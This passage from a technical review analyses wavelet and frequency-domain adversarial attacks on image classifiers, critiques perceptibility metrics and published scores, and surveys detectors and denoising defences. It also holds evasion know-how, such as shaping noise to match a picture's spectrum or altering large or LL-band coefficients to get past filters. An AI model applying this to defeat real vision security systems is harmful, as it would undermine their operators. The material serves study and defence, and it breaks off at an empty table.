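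The overall brightening barely lowers SSIM but has the maximum LF for a change of this size. The chessboard has an LF of zero but a poor SSIM. The same images can therefore make an attack look subtle on one measure and crude on the other.

Anshumaan and colleagues use the universal image quality index (UIQI), an older version of SSIM without the two constants, and scale it so that an unchanged picture scores 100. Without the constants, the index heavily penalizes small changes in smooth areas. If the original patch is perfectly flat, its covariance with the changed patch is zero, so adding even the faintest chessboard pattern gives a score of 0.

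Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures, not individual pairs. It passes both sets through the classifier Inception-v3, then compares the means and covariances of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features in each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower values mean more similar sets. If an attacker shuffled the pictures in a set so that each was replaced by a different one, the FID would be zero.

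Luo and colleagues describe FID as generally consistent with human judgement, but FID is computed from the features of Inception-v3, a classifier that adversarial perturbations can disturb. An attack that transfers well may shift these features and raise the FID without being any easier for a person to see.

Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of their own, normalised disturbance visibility (NDV), because they found that a concentrated patch of noise can be more obvious than scattered noise with the same L2 norm. NDV divides the L2 norm by the number of altered values (the L0 norm) and multiplies by 1,000:

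NDV = 1000 · L2 / L0

The full NDV formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. A higher NDV is supposed to mean a more visible change. If attacks alter every value in the picture, L0 is the same for all of them, and NDV is the L2 norm multiplied by a constant. For a 224×224 colour picture, which has 150,528 values, that constant is about 0.0066.

NDV can also rank changes in the wrong order. Changing one value in a picture by a single brightness step, which nobody could see, gives an NDV of about 3.9. The wavelet packet attack by Zhang and colleagues changed nearly every value in ImageNet images, by a root mean square of about 8 steps, and had an NDV of only 0.084.

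### The published scores

The table shows ImageNet results from four papers, although the UIQI figure also covers CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended DenseNet-121, and Nafi and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network. Higher is better for SSIM and UIQI, and lower is better for the other metrics. PerC-AL is an attack that minimises visible colour differences.

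| Source | Attack | L2 as published | SSIM | UIQI | FID | LF | NDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anshumaan and colleagues | WaveTransform, PGD and FGSM | – | – | above 99 | – | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues | PGD | 54.97 | – | – | 45.51 | 17.41 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | AdvDrop | 14.95 | – | – | 11.28 | 5.67 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | PerC-AL | 4.35 | – | – | 11.56 | 1.59 | – |
| Luo and colleagues | C&W | 1.51 | – | – | 12.14 | 0.67 | – |
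| Luo and colleagues | SSAH | 1.81 | – | – | 3.90 | 0.06 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Boundary Attack | 13.98 | 0.78 | – | – | – | 0.092 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Square Attack | 13.66 | 0.94 | – | – | – | 0.153 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SimBA | 4.59 | 0.99 | – | – | – | 0.031 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wavelet packet attack | 12.53 | 0.96 | – | – | – | 0.084 |
| Nafi and colleagues | AdvAD | – | 0.71 | – | 50.14 | – | – |
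| Nafi and colleagues | C&W | – | 0.98 | – | 6.77 | – | – |

Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. An attacker generally needs larger changes to fool a hardened network than an undefended one, and FID also depends on the number of pictures. Nafi and colleagues used 1,000 test pictures per dataset and note that FID is noisy in small batches.

All three attacks have UIQI scores above 99, so the metric doesn't distinguish between them. Anshumaan and colleagues conclude that the noise is imperceptible to humans. By the same reasoning, FGSM's noise would be imperceptible too, although FGSM changes every pixel value by the full perturbation budget.

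The scores are also surprisingly high. For noise unrelated to the picture, UIQI is 100 · 2s² / (2s² + n²), where s is the standard deviation of the picture's brightness and n is that of the noise. FGSM at a budget of 0.03 has an n of about 7.7 brightness steps, so a window would need an s of about 54 to score 99. Few of the 8×8 windows normally used for UIQI vary that much in a photograph, but a whole photograph often does. Anshumaan and colleagues may therefore have computed the index over whole pictures. If so, their scores don't depend on whether the noise is in smooth sky or rough gravel.

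In the paper's figures that show the wavelet bands separately, the noise is obvious in the detail bands, most of all in HH, but the rebuilt pictures look close to the originals.

### A column of squared lengths

Luo and colleagues limited PGD to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The largest possible L2 norm under that limit is about 12.2 for a 224×224 colour picture, but the published figure is 54.97. The published LF, which measures the coarse part of the perturbation, is also too large at 17.41, because that part can't have a larger L2 norm than the whole.

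The figures make sense if both columns contain squared L2 norms. Changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 norm 7 times as large on an ImageNet picture as on a CIFAR-10 picture, and a squared norm 49 times as large. For MIM, a version of iterative FGSM with momentum, the published figure rises from 1.90 on CIFAR-10 to 91.78 on ImageNet, a factor of 48.

Taking square roots gives lengths of about 7.4 for PGD, 1.23 for C&W and 1.35 for SSAH. Spread evenly over the picture, perturbations of these lengths would change each value by 4.9, 0.81 and 0.88 brightness steps. PGD's perturbations would then be 5.5 times as long as SSAH's instead of 30 times, which is much closer to the factor of about three that Li, He and colleagues measured in their own test.

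If both columns are squared, dividing LF by L2 also gives the share of the perturbation's energy in the coarse band. Noise of equal strength at every frequency would have 25% of its energy in that band.

| Attack | Coarse share on CIFAR-10 | Coarse share on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 27% | 32% |
| MIM | 25% | 43% |
| C&W | 28% | 44% |
| Feature attack without the wavelet penalty | 24% | 45% |
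| SSAH | 12% | 3% |

These shares are rough because each divides one average by another. They fit the evidence in the third section that ordinary perturbations have a fairly uniform spectrum on CIFAR-10 and that the spectrum depends on the dataset. The wavelet penalty lowered LF only from 0.17 to 0.13 on CIFAR-100, so it was much less effective there than on ImageNet.

### Is SSAH harder to see than C&W?

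PGD is a poor baseline for this comparison because it isn't designed to make a smaller change than its budget allows. Luo and colleagues ran it for ten steps on every picture, even if fewer would have fooled the network. It succeeded on 99.98% of pictures, so a much smaller budget might have been enough. Its high scores reflect its failure to stop early as well as the frequencies it changes.

C&W is a fairer comparison because it also tries to keep its changes small. Its L2 entry is 1.51, against 1.81 for SSAH. If these entries are squared, SSAH's perturbations were about 9% larger in L2 norm. SSAH's maximum change per pixel value is smaller, at 0.01 against 0.04, or about 3 brightness steps against 10. This would favour SSAH if a single large change on a smooth background is easier to notice than many small ones, which it could be.

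SSAH's lead on LF is less informative, because LF is almost the same as SSAH's own wavelet penalty, but with an L2 norm instead of an L1 norm. Luo and colleagues also report a perceptual colour difference, on which PerC-AL scores 90.62, SSAH 124.32 and C&W 152.51. Each attack does best on the measure closest to what it minimises, which is colour difference for PerC-AL, L2 for C&W and coarse change (LF) for SSAH.

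FID is better evidence, since none of these attacks optimises it, and SSAH has a clear lead of 3.90 to C&W's 12.14. But the settings put C&W at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues gave it a confidence margin of 40, which means it pushes the wrong label's raw score towards 40 points above the correct label's. Nafi and colleagues write that this margin is usually zero. A smaller margin would allow smaller changes to the image, which would probably improve C&W's FID.

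Nafi and colleagues tested C&W with a margin of zero and carefully chosen settings. It fooled the adversarially trained ImageNet network on 98.5% of pictures, with an SSIM of 0.98. AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be inconspicuous, fooled the same network on 89.2%, with an SSIM of 0.71. But when Li, He and colleagues tested undefended networks, AdvAD made smaller changes than SSAH. An attack's visibility therefore depends heavily on the network it has to fool, and SSAH's best scores come from an undefended one.

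SSAH's advantage over C&W also narrows when the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. On ImageNet, its FID rises to 6.42 and its LF to 0.47, compared with 12.93 and 0.84 for C&W. Its L2 is 3.38, nearly twice C&W's 1.85.

### How much comes from the wavelet constraint

SSAH combines a feature loss, self-paced weights and the wavelet penalty. The ablation adds them one at a time on ImageNet:

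| Version | L2 as published | FID | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature loss only | 3.12 | 5.83 | 1.40 |
| With self-paced weights | 2.34 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| With weights and wavelet penalty (SSAH) | 1.81 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

With the feature loss alone, the attack's FID is 6.31 points lower than C&W's. The weights lower it by another 1.20 points and the wavelet penalty by 0.73. The penalty therefore accounts for about 9% of SSAH's FID improvement over C&W, but about three quarters of the fall in LF.

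Even the 0.73 points may not come from moving the changes to finer detail. The penalty also made the perturbations smaller, and smaller changes at any frequency should lower FID. A cleaner test would compare the attack with and without the penalty at equal L2 norm and equal success.

The feature loss probably does well on FID partly because it stops driving changes to the image once the features are different enough, while C&W had to reach its wide margin. Transfer may also explain part of PGD's higher FID, since PGD's examples transferred much better than SSAH's in the tests by Li, He and colleagues. It is unlikely to explain C&W's higher FID, because C&W transferred less well than SSAH in the tests of commercial image services.

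### The wavelet packet attack and NDV

Zhang and colleagues' attack makes larger changes than SimBA by every measure they report. On DenseNet-121, its largest change to any value averages 0.29 (74 brightness steps), compared with 0.05 (about 13 steps) for SimBA. A change of 74 steps could be visible on a smooth surface even if the rest of the picture looks untouched.

Compared with Boundary Attack, the wavelet attack has a slightly lower L2 norm (12.53 against 13.98) but a much better SSIM (0.96 against 0.78). The large difference in SSIM may be because the wavelet attack puts some of its changes into the lowest frequency band, and smooth changes in brightness reduce SSIM only slightly. In the ablation on CIFAR-10, however, SSIM rounds to 0.99 for all seven combinations of bands while the L2 norm ranges from 1.79 to 2.66, so SSIM at that precision can't be used to choose the least visible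 band.

NDV provides little information beyond the L2 norm in this comparison. Multiplying each published L2 norm by 0.0066 gives almost exactly the published NDV for five of the six attacks. The exception is Square Attack, which, judging by its figures, altered only about 59% of the values.

Adding noise could improve Square Attack's NDV. In an image with the attack's average L2 norm of 13.66 and NDV of 0.153, changing each untouched value by one brightness step would raise the L2 norm only to 13.69 but lower the NDV to 0.091. The original patches would be just as visible.

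NDV also depends on picture size. Against ResNet-50, the wavelet attack's NDV is 0.760 on CIFAR-10 and 0.086 on ImageNet, although the average change per value is only about 28% larger on CIFAR-10. If every value changes by the same amount, the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values while L0 grows in proportion to that number, so a larger picture gets a lower NDV.

Zhang and colleagues say that NDV aligns closely with human perception. Their evidence is three sets of example pictures in which Square Attack leaves more noticeable colour variations than their own attack at nearly the same L2 norm. The examples support the claim that L2 can miss visible patches, but the authors would need viewer ratings and a wider range of attacks to show that NDV predicts what people see.

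### Tests with people

The papers on WaveTransform, SSAH and the wavelet packet attack describe no experiment testing whether people could spot the changes. They rely on formulas and on sample pictures chosen by the researchers. To make the perturbations visible in some samples, Luo and colleagues multiply them by 25 and Zhang and colleagues by 10. These magnified samples show where the changes are, but a viewer may not see them in the actual picture.

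The paper on Wavelet-AdvGAN, *Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Wavelet Transform*, comes closest to reporting a human test. It gives a "visual perceptibility" score of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for a baseline, and a lower score seems to mean less visible changes. But it doesn't say who gave the scores, how many people took part, what they saw or what the numbers on the scale mean. Its statement on informed consent reads "Not applicable", which suggests there may have been no human raters. Even if people did give the scores, 2.8 out of 5 would be weak evidence that the changes are invisible.

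The paper's norms don't show whether people can see the changes either, because they contradict each other. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists a largest change of 0.0079 per value and an L2 norm of 1.9975. Each image has 3,072 values, so with that largest change the L2 norm can't exceed about 0.44.

A direct test would show people the original and the altered picture in random order and ask which one was altered. Someone who sees no difference will be right about half the time. In 100 trials, guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 96% of the time, so a score of 75 would be strong evidence that the change is visible. Comparing SSAH with C&W would also require matching the two attacks' success rates on the same network and keeping the picture size and viewing distance fixed.

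Researchers should also show people the altered pictures without the originals, because a person who meets an adversarial example in practice rarely has the original for comparison. People may easily notice a slight brightening of the whole picture when the two versions alternate on a screen, but miss it when they see only the altered one. A patch of coloured noise in a clear sky can look wrong even without the original.

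## Whether software can detect the changes

Like a person looking at an adversarial example, a program that checks incoming pictures for attacks doesn't have the original. It has to compare the picture with what clean pictures are normally like. But software reads exact pixel values, so it can detect differences far too faint for anyone to see.

Early work on detectors sometimes overlooked the difference between changes people can see and changes software can detect. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) argues that sample statistics are unlikely to separate adversarial images from legitimate ones, because the changes are inherently imperceptible. Later detectors based on image statistics nevertheless caught some attacks almost every time.

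### Too much energy in the fine detail

The simplest frequency-based test measures the energy in a detail band and flags pictures that have too much. For example, the Haar transform of a 32-by-32-pixel patch of clear sky, in one colour channel, has 256 HH coefficients. The sky has no texture, so these coefficients contain little except camera noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step, so do the coefficients, because the transform is orthogonal. Their squares then average about 1.

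If an attacker randomly moves 64% of the pixels up or down by one brightness step, nobody could see the change, but the average square of the HH coefficients rises from 1 to 1.64. That average normally varies by only about 0.09 between clean patches, so the rise is about seven times the normal variation.

In a patch of gravel, the HH coefficients might have a standard deviation of 20. The same change raises their average square from 400 to 400.64, while random variation shifts it by about 35. A detector would need about seven million HH coefficients to tell the difference reliably, but a 224×224 colour picture has only 37,632.

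Hiding changes in texture therefore helps against both viewers and software, while hiding them in the finest detail helps only against viewers. Watson and colleagues found that people are least sensitive to noise in HH, but natural images have very little energy there, so a small addition is large by comparison. Similarly, a change in the blue channel is much harder to see than the same change in the green channel, but a program that reads each channel separately detects both equally well.

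The sky example assumes that the normal noise level is known in advance. Another camera might produce twice the noise energy, and JPEG compression might remove most of it. A threshold loose enough to accept pictures from both cameras would miss the attack. Practical detectors therefore learn from many clean and attacked pictures, and use thousands of measurements instead of one.

### A detector that reads Fourier magnitudes

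Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built a detector that needs only the picture and no access to the classifier. It works as follows:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel.
2. Keep the magnitude of every coefficient, which gives the strength of that wave, and discard the phase, which gives its position.
3. List all the magnitudes. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072.
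4. Multiply each magnitude by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the total to a probability that the picture is adversarial.

The last step is logistic regression. With magnitudes mᵢ, weights wᵢ and a constant b, the probability is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ wᵢmᵢ))

FGSM with a budget of 0.03 on one 32×32 channel shows why this can work. If the noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, its magnitude in each coefficient is about 0.96. This typically changes a clean low-frequency coefficient's magnitude from 50 to 50.01, and a high-frequency one's from 0.5 to 1.08. A perturbation a tenth as large would raise the high-frequency magnitude only to 0.51, well within the normal variation between pictures.

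Harder and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. They kept the images that each attack had changed successfully and paired them with their originals, which gave about 8,000 pairs. They trained a separate detector for each attack on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. Besides the attacks already described, they used DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between two labels and stops once the label changes. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their precision and recall.

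| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Attacked images caught (%) | False alarms on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1 | 98.5 | 2.3 |
| Iterative FGSM | 93.5 | 93.5 | 6.5 |
| PGD | 93.6 | 93.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepFool | 59.0 | 53.2 | 40 |
| C&W | 54.7 | 51.0 | 42 |

Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the detector almost completely fails on DeepFool and C&W. Both attacks are designed to keep their changes small, whereas FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget even when a smaller change would fool the classifier.

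FGSM leaves fairly crude traces. A decision tree, which compares one magnitude at a time with a threshold, detected the attack with 95.2% accuracy. A detector that used the phase of the images themselves, instead of the magnitude, failed on every attack.

For the more difficult attacks, Harder and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the classifier's feature maps (its intermediate outputs) instead of the picture. This second detector, which used phases from every other activation layer, performed well on all five attacks. But it has to run inside the classifier, so a separate program with access only to the picture can't use it.

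*MANI-Pure* (2025) also reports differences in fine detail. The spectra of adversarial images match those of clean ones at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high frequencies, where they have irregular peaks. The paper also says common attacks concentrate their noise at high frequencies, which seems to conflict with the uniform spectrum that Yin and colleagues found for ordinary networks. A detector can work in either case, because even uniform noise stands out most at frequencies where the picture has little energy.

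How easily software can detect the changes also depends on how large the attack allows them to be. The relative cosine maps of Wang, Yang and colleagues showed large changes at middle and high frequencies, but they came from FGSM and PGD attacks with a limit of 0.15. This is nearly five times a more usual limit of 8/255 and allows about 23 times as much noise energy. The same pattern would be much fainter at the smaller limit.

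### Borrowing from the search for hidden messages

Steganalysis is the detection of messages hidden in ordinary files. A message hidden in a photograph changes many pixels by tiny amounts, as an adversarial perturbation does, so steganalysis tools also work well for detecting adversarial examples.

One common detection method is to predict each pixel from its neighbours and study the errors. In a smooth row with brightness 100, 101, 102, 103, each pixel is 1 brighter than the one before it. Adding 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 101, 100, 103, 102, and the differences between neighbours become −1, 3, −1. Such zigzags are rare in smooth parts of a photograph, so a detector can count them. Haar detail coefficients measure the same kind of difference.

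In *Detection Based Defense Against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu et al. (2019) improved these features by estimating how likely an attack is to have changed each part of the picture. This helps because most of a picture may contain little evidence of an attack. If an attack mainly alters the outline of a bird, unusual differences along that outline should count for more than the same differences elsewhere.

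*Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares steganalysis with other detectors on ImageNet pictures altered to fool a ResNet-34. The steganalysis detector uses a standard set of hand-designed features called the Spatial Rich Model. The other detectors include feature squeezing, which simplifies the picture and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes, and the paper's own detector, PACA. DDN and EAD are attacks that aim for very slight changes. The figures are detection accuracies in per cent.

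| Attack | Feature squeezing | Steganalysis | PACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.55 | 99.68 | 99.32 |
| C&W | 55.47 | 87.24 | 96.05 |
| EAD | 54.75 | 74.82 | 89.22 |
| DDN | 69.63 | 65.62 | 91.47 |

Steganalysis did much better on C&W here than the Fourier detector did on CIFAR-10. The two tests used different networks and attack settings, and picture size may also have contributed. A 224×224 picture has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, so a detector can pick up a much fainter statistical pattern.

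PACA combines two networks. One looks for faint noise in the picture, and its early layers omit average pooling, a common step that replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with their average. Averaging 2×2 groups is the same as keeping only the Haar LL band, apart from a constant factor, so it would discard the detail the detector needs.

The other network looks for signs of low confidence in the classifier. An attack that makes the smallest possible change usually stops just after the label becomes wrong, when the classifier scores the wrong label only slightly above the next one. Chen and colleagues compute a loss that is high when the classifier's confidence in its prediction is low, and give the detector the size of this loss's gradient at each pixel. Removing this second network lowered accuracy on DDN from 91.47% to 76.19%, and removing the first lowered accuracy on C&W from 96.05%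 to 68.47%.

WaveTransform returns the first image that fools the classifier. The classifier may have low confidence in its wrong label for that image, whichever wavelet bands the attacker changed, so a detector might catch the image without examining its frequencies.

When Chen and colleagues trained the steganalysis detector on one attack and tested it on a different one, its accuracy was often about 50%, no better than guessing, though PACA generalised much better. So a high detection rate for PGD is weak evidence of how well the same detector would detect a wavelet attack it wasn't trained on.

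### Two classifiers that should agree

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, use wavelets in the detector itself. Their Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) adds a second classifier, which they call the dual classifier, and looks for pictures on which the two respond differently. The procedure is:

1. The original classifier scores the picture for each label.
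2. A weighted average wavelet transform converts the picture into a different representation.
3. The dual classifier scores this version for the same labels.
4. The detector compares the two sets of scores and flags the picture if they differ in a way that is unusual for clean pictures.

The method depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which separates images that receive different labels. Tian and colleagues argue that adversarial images tend to lie near parts of the boundary that curve sharply. For example, the first classifier's "ostrich" region might have a narrow spike that extends into its "bus" region, and an attack on that classifier moves a picture of a bus into the spike. The second classifier uses a different representation of the image, so its boundary may have no spike there, in which case it still labels the picture "bus". A normal picture of a bus lies far from any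 spike, so both classifiers agree on it.

A linear classifier on pixels has an exact equivalent on orthogonal wavelet coefficients, because multiplying both the weights and the image by the transform leaves their dot product unchanged. The wavelet transform alone therefore doesn't guarantee a different decision boundary. The two boundaries can differ because the transform weights its components and because a convolutional network processes a set of sub-bands differently from an image.

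Tian and colleagues report that their method outperformed three earlier detection methods, including feature squeezing, in tests on ResNet and VGG networks, particularly when the perturbations were small. Harder and colleagues found almost no signal in an image's Fourier magnitudes for perturbations in this range.

SID should also apply to wavelet attacks, although Tian and colleagues expect it to catch adversarial images designed in a single domain, usually pixels. Changing an image's wavelet coefficients also changes its pixels, and WaveTransform uses only the gradients of the classifier it attacks, so its examples are not designed to fool a second classifier as well. They might still do so by transfer, as pixel attacks might.

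A detector can use a single classifier by comparing its responses to different versions of the same picture. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation*, Tian et al. (2018) rotated or shifted each picture and checked how the classifier responded. They detected nearly 99% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Against white-box attackers, a version with random transformations detected about 70%.

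Harder and colleagues note that detectors often fail against attackers who know about them, citing work by Carlini and Wagner that Tramèr and colleagues later confirmed. Liu and colleagues expect their detector to be harder for such attackers to fool because it isn't a neural network.

Chen and colleagues tested PACA against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector, and C&W's success rate on ImageNet fell from 77.8% to 7.0%. The first figure nearly equals the classifier's clean accuracy of 78%, so both rates are probably percentages of all the pictures, including those the classifier already got wrong. If so, C&W had originally succeeded on nearly every picture the classifier got right, and the informed attacker still succeeded on about 9% of them. This is encouraging, but the detector's designers tried only one such attack, and a more determined attacker might do better.

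### Wavelet attacks and pixel attacks on the same detector

Najafi and colleagues tested a Fourier-based detector on both kinds of attack, using the mixture of brain scans described earlier. Clean scans make up 37% of the mixture, and scans altered by the three wavelet attacks, which change only the coarse band, make up 27%.

With this mixture, a detector that missed every wavelet attack but made no other mistakes would be 73% accurate overall. One that flagged every picture would score 63% without distinguishing attacked pictures from clean ones. Comparing wavelet and pixel attacks therefore requires the detection rate for each attack and the false-alarm rate on clean scans.

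Attacks on the coarse band should be harder for a Fourier detector to find than ordinary PGD attacks. If the attacker changes only the Haar LL band and the 2×2 blocks change independently, about 33% of the perturbation's energy lies in the upper half of the frequency range along at least one axis, compared with 75% for noise spread evenly over all frequencies. The highest eighth of the frequencies along a row contains 0.3% of the energy, compared with 12.5% for the evenly spread noise.

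A detector that measures only first-level Haar detail would miss an attack that changes only the LL band, because the three detail bands stay the same as in the clean picture unless clipping or rounding changes them. But the attack leaves a grid of 2×2 blocks. If the detector removes the first row and first column before applying the transform, each new block contains pixels from four different old blocks, and the HH band contains as much noise as it would under an ordinary pixel attack of the same strength. A detector could therefore reveal the attack's restriction to LL by comparing the two alignments. Clean pictures should not show this difference, although JPEG compression can leave a grid of its own.

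Detection rates on one set of brain scans may also be higher than they would be on photographs, for both wavelet and pixel attacks. Brain scans typically show the head against a nearly black background with almost no fine detail. On pure black, FGSM can only brighten pixels, because clipping removes every downward change, so it leaves scattered bright dots that a clean scan doesn't have. The scans are also much more alike than photographs of animals, vehicles and landscapes, which makes it easier to learn what a clean one looks like.

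An attack on HH alone should have the opposite result from one on LL. If every pixel changes by the full budget of eight brightness steps, noise spread evenly over all four bands gives the HH coefficients an average square of 64. Putting all the noise into HH raises this to 256. Anshumaan and colleagues found the effects of WaveTransform's noise most obvious in HH, which would also be a natural band for a detector to check.

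It is harder to judge whether detectors can catch SSAH, because Luo and colleagues published it in 2022 and the detector papers from 2021 and earlier couldn't include it. The measurements in the previous section give a rough estimate of how strong a signal each attack leaves in the detail bands of ImageNet pictures, assuming the published lengths are squared.

| Attack | Typical change per pixel value (brightness steps) | Share of energy in LL | Average squared change per detail coefficient |
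|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.9 | 32% | 22 |
| SSAH | 0.88 | 3% | 1.0 |
| C&W | 0.81 | 44% | 0.48 |

SSAH puts about a twentieth as much energy into the detail bands as PGD does, but about twice as much as C&W. On energy alone, it should therefore be much harder to detect than PGD and somewhat easier to detect than C&W. SSAH's wavelet penalty protects the coarse image by pushing the changes into the detail bands, where software can most easily measure them.

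SSAH could still be harder to detect than C&W, because it concentrates its changes at edges and in textures, where the picture's own detail hides them. A fair test would run both attacks against the same network and detector, with the detector trained on each attack. It would also match their success rates, since an attack can always be made harder to detect by letting it fail more often.

### Noise with the same spectrum as the picture

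An attacker could also try to shape the noise so that it doesn't stand out at any frequency. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes such an attack, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), which uses the discrete cosine transform instead of wavelets. Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published it in *IEEE Access* in December 2025.

IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then reshapes it so that its strength at each frequency follows an envelope calculated from the picture. A picture with little fine detail gets little fine noise, and a picture of coarse fabric can have more. SSAH and most of the other attacks described so far instead favour or protect the same bands in every picture.

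In the third section's estimates, evenly spread noise had about 0.08% as much energy as the picture in the lowest wavelet packet band and 139% as much in the highest. If an attacker redistributed the same total energy to match the picture's distribution across bands, the perturbation would have about 0.6% as much energy as the picture in every band. A detector that looks for excess energy at high frequencies would find almost no excess in this perturbation.

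This has two drawbacks for the attacker. About 97% of the noise would now lie in the lowest band, where people generally see changes more easily. The classifier may also be less sensitive to noise of that shape, so the attacker might need more of it.

Noise can match the spectrum of a whole picture and still stand out in parts of it. Suppose half a picture is sky, where the HH coefficients have an average square of 1, and half is gravel, where it is 400. The average over the whole picture is about 200, so noise with 0.6% of that energy, spread evenly, adds about 1.2 to the average square everywhere. This is negligible in the gravel but more than doubles the energy in the sky. A Fourier detector that reads only magnitudes would miss this, because magnitudes don't record where in the picture the energy is. A wavelet detector could find it by checking the sky separately.

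An attack that multiplies wavelet coefficients, such as the one by Takahashi and colleagues, avoids this problem because it leaves zero coefficients unchanged. Their attack mostly weakens detail, so its results may statistically resemble slightly blurred photographs. A detector that flagged every picture with too little detail would also flag many out-of-focus photographs.

Doshisha University reports that IFAP fooled a wide range of networks and that its altered images stayed closer to the originals in structure and texture than images from existing attacks. The tests covered house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabrics. The university says that security filters easily detect the usual grainy noise, but it describes no test of IFAP against a detector. It does report that IFAP's changes survive compression and blurring better, but these processes remove noise without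 detecting it.

Yoshida and Okuda also introduced a measure called Freq_Cossim, the cosine similarity between the spectral profiles of the noise and the original picture. A high score wouldn't prove that a detector will miss the noise. For example, if the picture has strengths of 100, 10 and 1 at low, middle and high frequencies, and the noise has 10, 1 and 1, the noise is ten times too strong at high frequencies to match the picture's profile. The cosine similarity of these raw values is still 0.996, because the largest values dominate it. Using logarithms or comparing each frequency separately would make the mismatch clearer.

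### When almost every picture is clean

Detector papers usually test on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. An online service may receive thousands of clean pictures for every attack, and this changes what an alarm means. Let r be the share of pictures that are adversarial, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean pictures that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is:

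dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

If one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures will raise mostly false alarms. Among a million pictures, 100 would be adversarial, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.94%, would be real.

The Fourier detector of Harder and colleagues caught 93.3% of PGD examples, and 93.8% of its alarms were real in a test where half the pictures were adversarial. If one picture in 10,000 were adversarial, it would raise about 62,000 false alarms per million pictures, and about one alarm in 660 would be real. In tests by Chen and colleagues, steganalysis was 99.68% accurate on PGD. If its errors were divided equally between clean and attacked pictures, about 3% of its alarms would be real at the same attack rate.

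For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095%, or one in roughly 10,500 clean pictures. Most published tests are too small to measure a rate that low. Harder and colleagues had about 1,600 clean pictures in their CIFAR-10 test set, on which a detector that good and one several times worse would both probably raise no false alarms.

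The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A rate of 1% may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the picture to a slower second check, but probably not if it blocks a customer or delays a medical diagnosis. An operator can also look for several alarms from the same user, which would be particularly useful against attacks that rely on many queries, such as SimBA.

Requiring two detectors to agree would also help if they made their mistakes independently. Two detectors that each catch 95% of attacks and falsely flag 1% of clean images would together catch about 90% of attacks and falsely flag 0.01% of clean images, and nearly half of their joint alarms would be real. But their mistakes are likely to overlap. A grainy photograph taken at night has unusual energy in its detail bands, its Fourier spectrum and its steganalysis features, so it could set off all three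 kinds of detector.

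## Filtering, compression and robust training

A defender who can't reliably tell attacked pictures from clean ones can filter every picture before classification or train the classifier to tolerate small changes. Filters mostly remove faint, fine detail, so they should stop attacks on the detail bands more often than attacks on the low-frequency LL band. Robust training targets changes of any frequency within the pixel budget.

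### Shrinking small coefficients

Wavelet denoising relies on the fact that an edge produces a few large detail coefficients, while noise adds a little to nearly all of them. The defender applies the DWT, removes the small detail coefficients and rebuilds the picture. Hard thresholding sets every coefficient of magnitude T or less to zero and keeps the rest. Soft thresholding also moves the rest towards zero by T:

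soft(w) = sign(w) · max(|w| − T, 0)

Suppose a clean picture has detail coefficients of 20, 3 and 0, and an attacker changes them by +2, −2 and +2. With T = 3, the filters give:

| Picture | Before filtering | Hard threshold | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20, 3, 0 | 20, 0, 0 | 17, 0, 0 |
| Attacked | 22, 1, 2 | 22, 0, 0 | 19, 0, 0 |

Either filter reduces the energy of the difference between the two pictures from 12 to 4. But it also removes the clean picture's middle coefficient, which was faint but real detail, and leaves the change to the largest coefficient intact. An attacker can therefore get past the filter by changing coefficients that are already large, as the attack by Takahashi and colleagues does, or by changing LL, which denoisers normally don't alter.

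The threshold matters as much as the rule. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, got their best results with BayesShrink, which sets a separate threshold for each band:

T = σ² / σₓ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₓ is that of the clean coefficients in the band. If σ is 2, a picture of clear sky with σₓ = 1 has a threshold T of 4, which removes most of the noise, while a picture of gravel with σₓ = 20 has a threshold of 0.2, which removes almost none. If half the picture is sky and half is gravel, σₓ is about 14 and T is about 0.28, so most of the noise in the sky also remains.

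### What the filter adds, and what it costs

Prakash and colleagues combined wavelet denoising with "pixel deflection", which replaces each of 100 randomly chosen pixels with a random neighbour. They tested both steps on ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Wavelet denoising | Pixel deflection | Deflection and denoising |
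|---|---|---|---|---|---|
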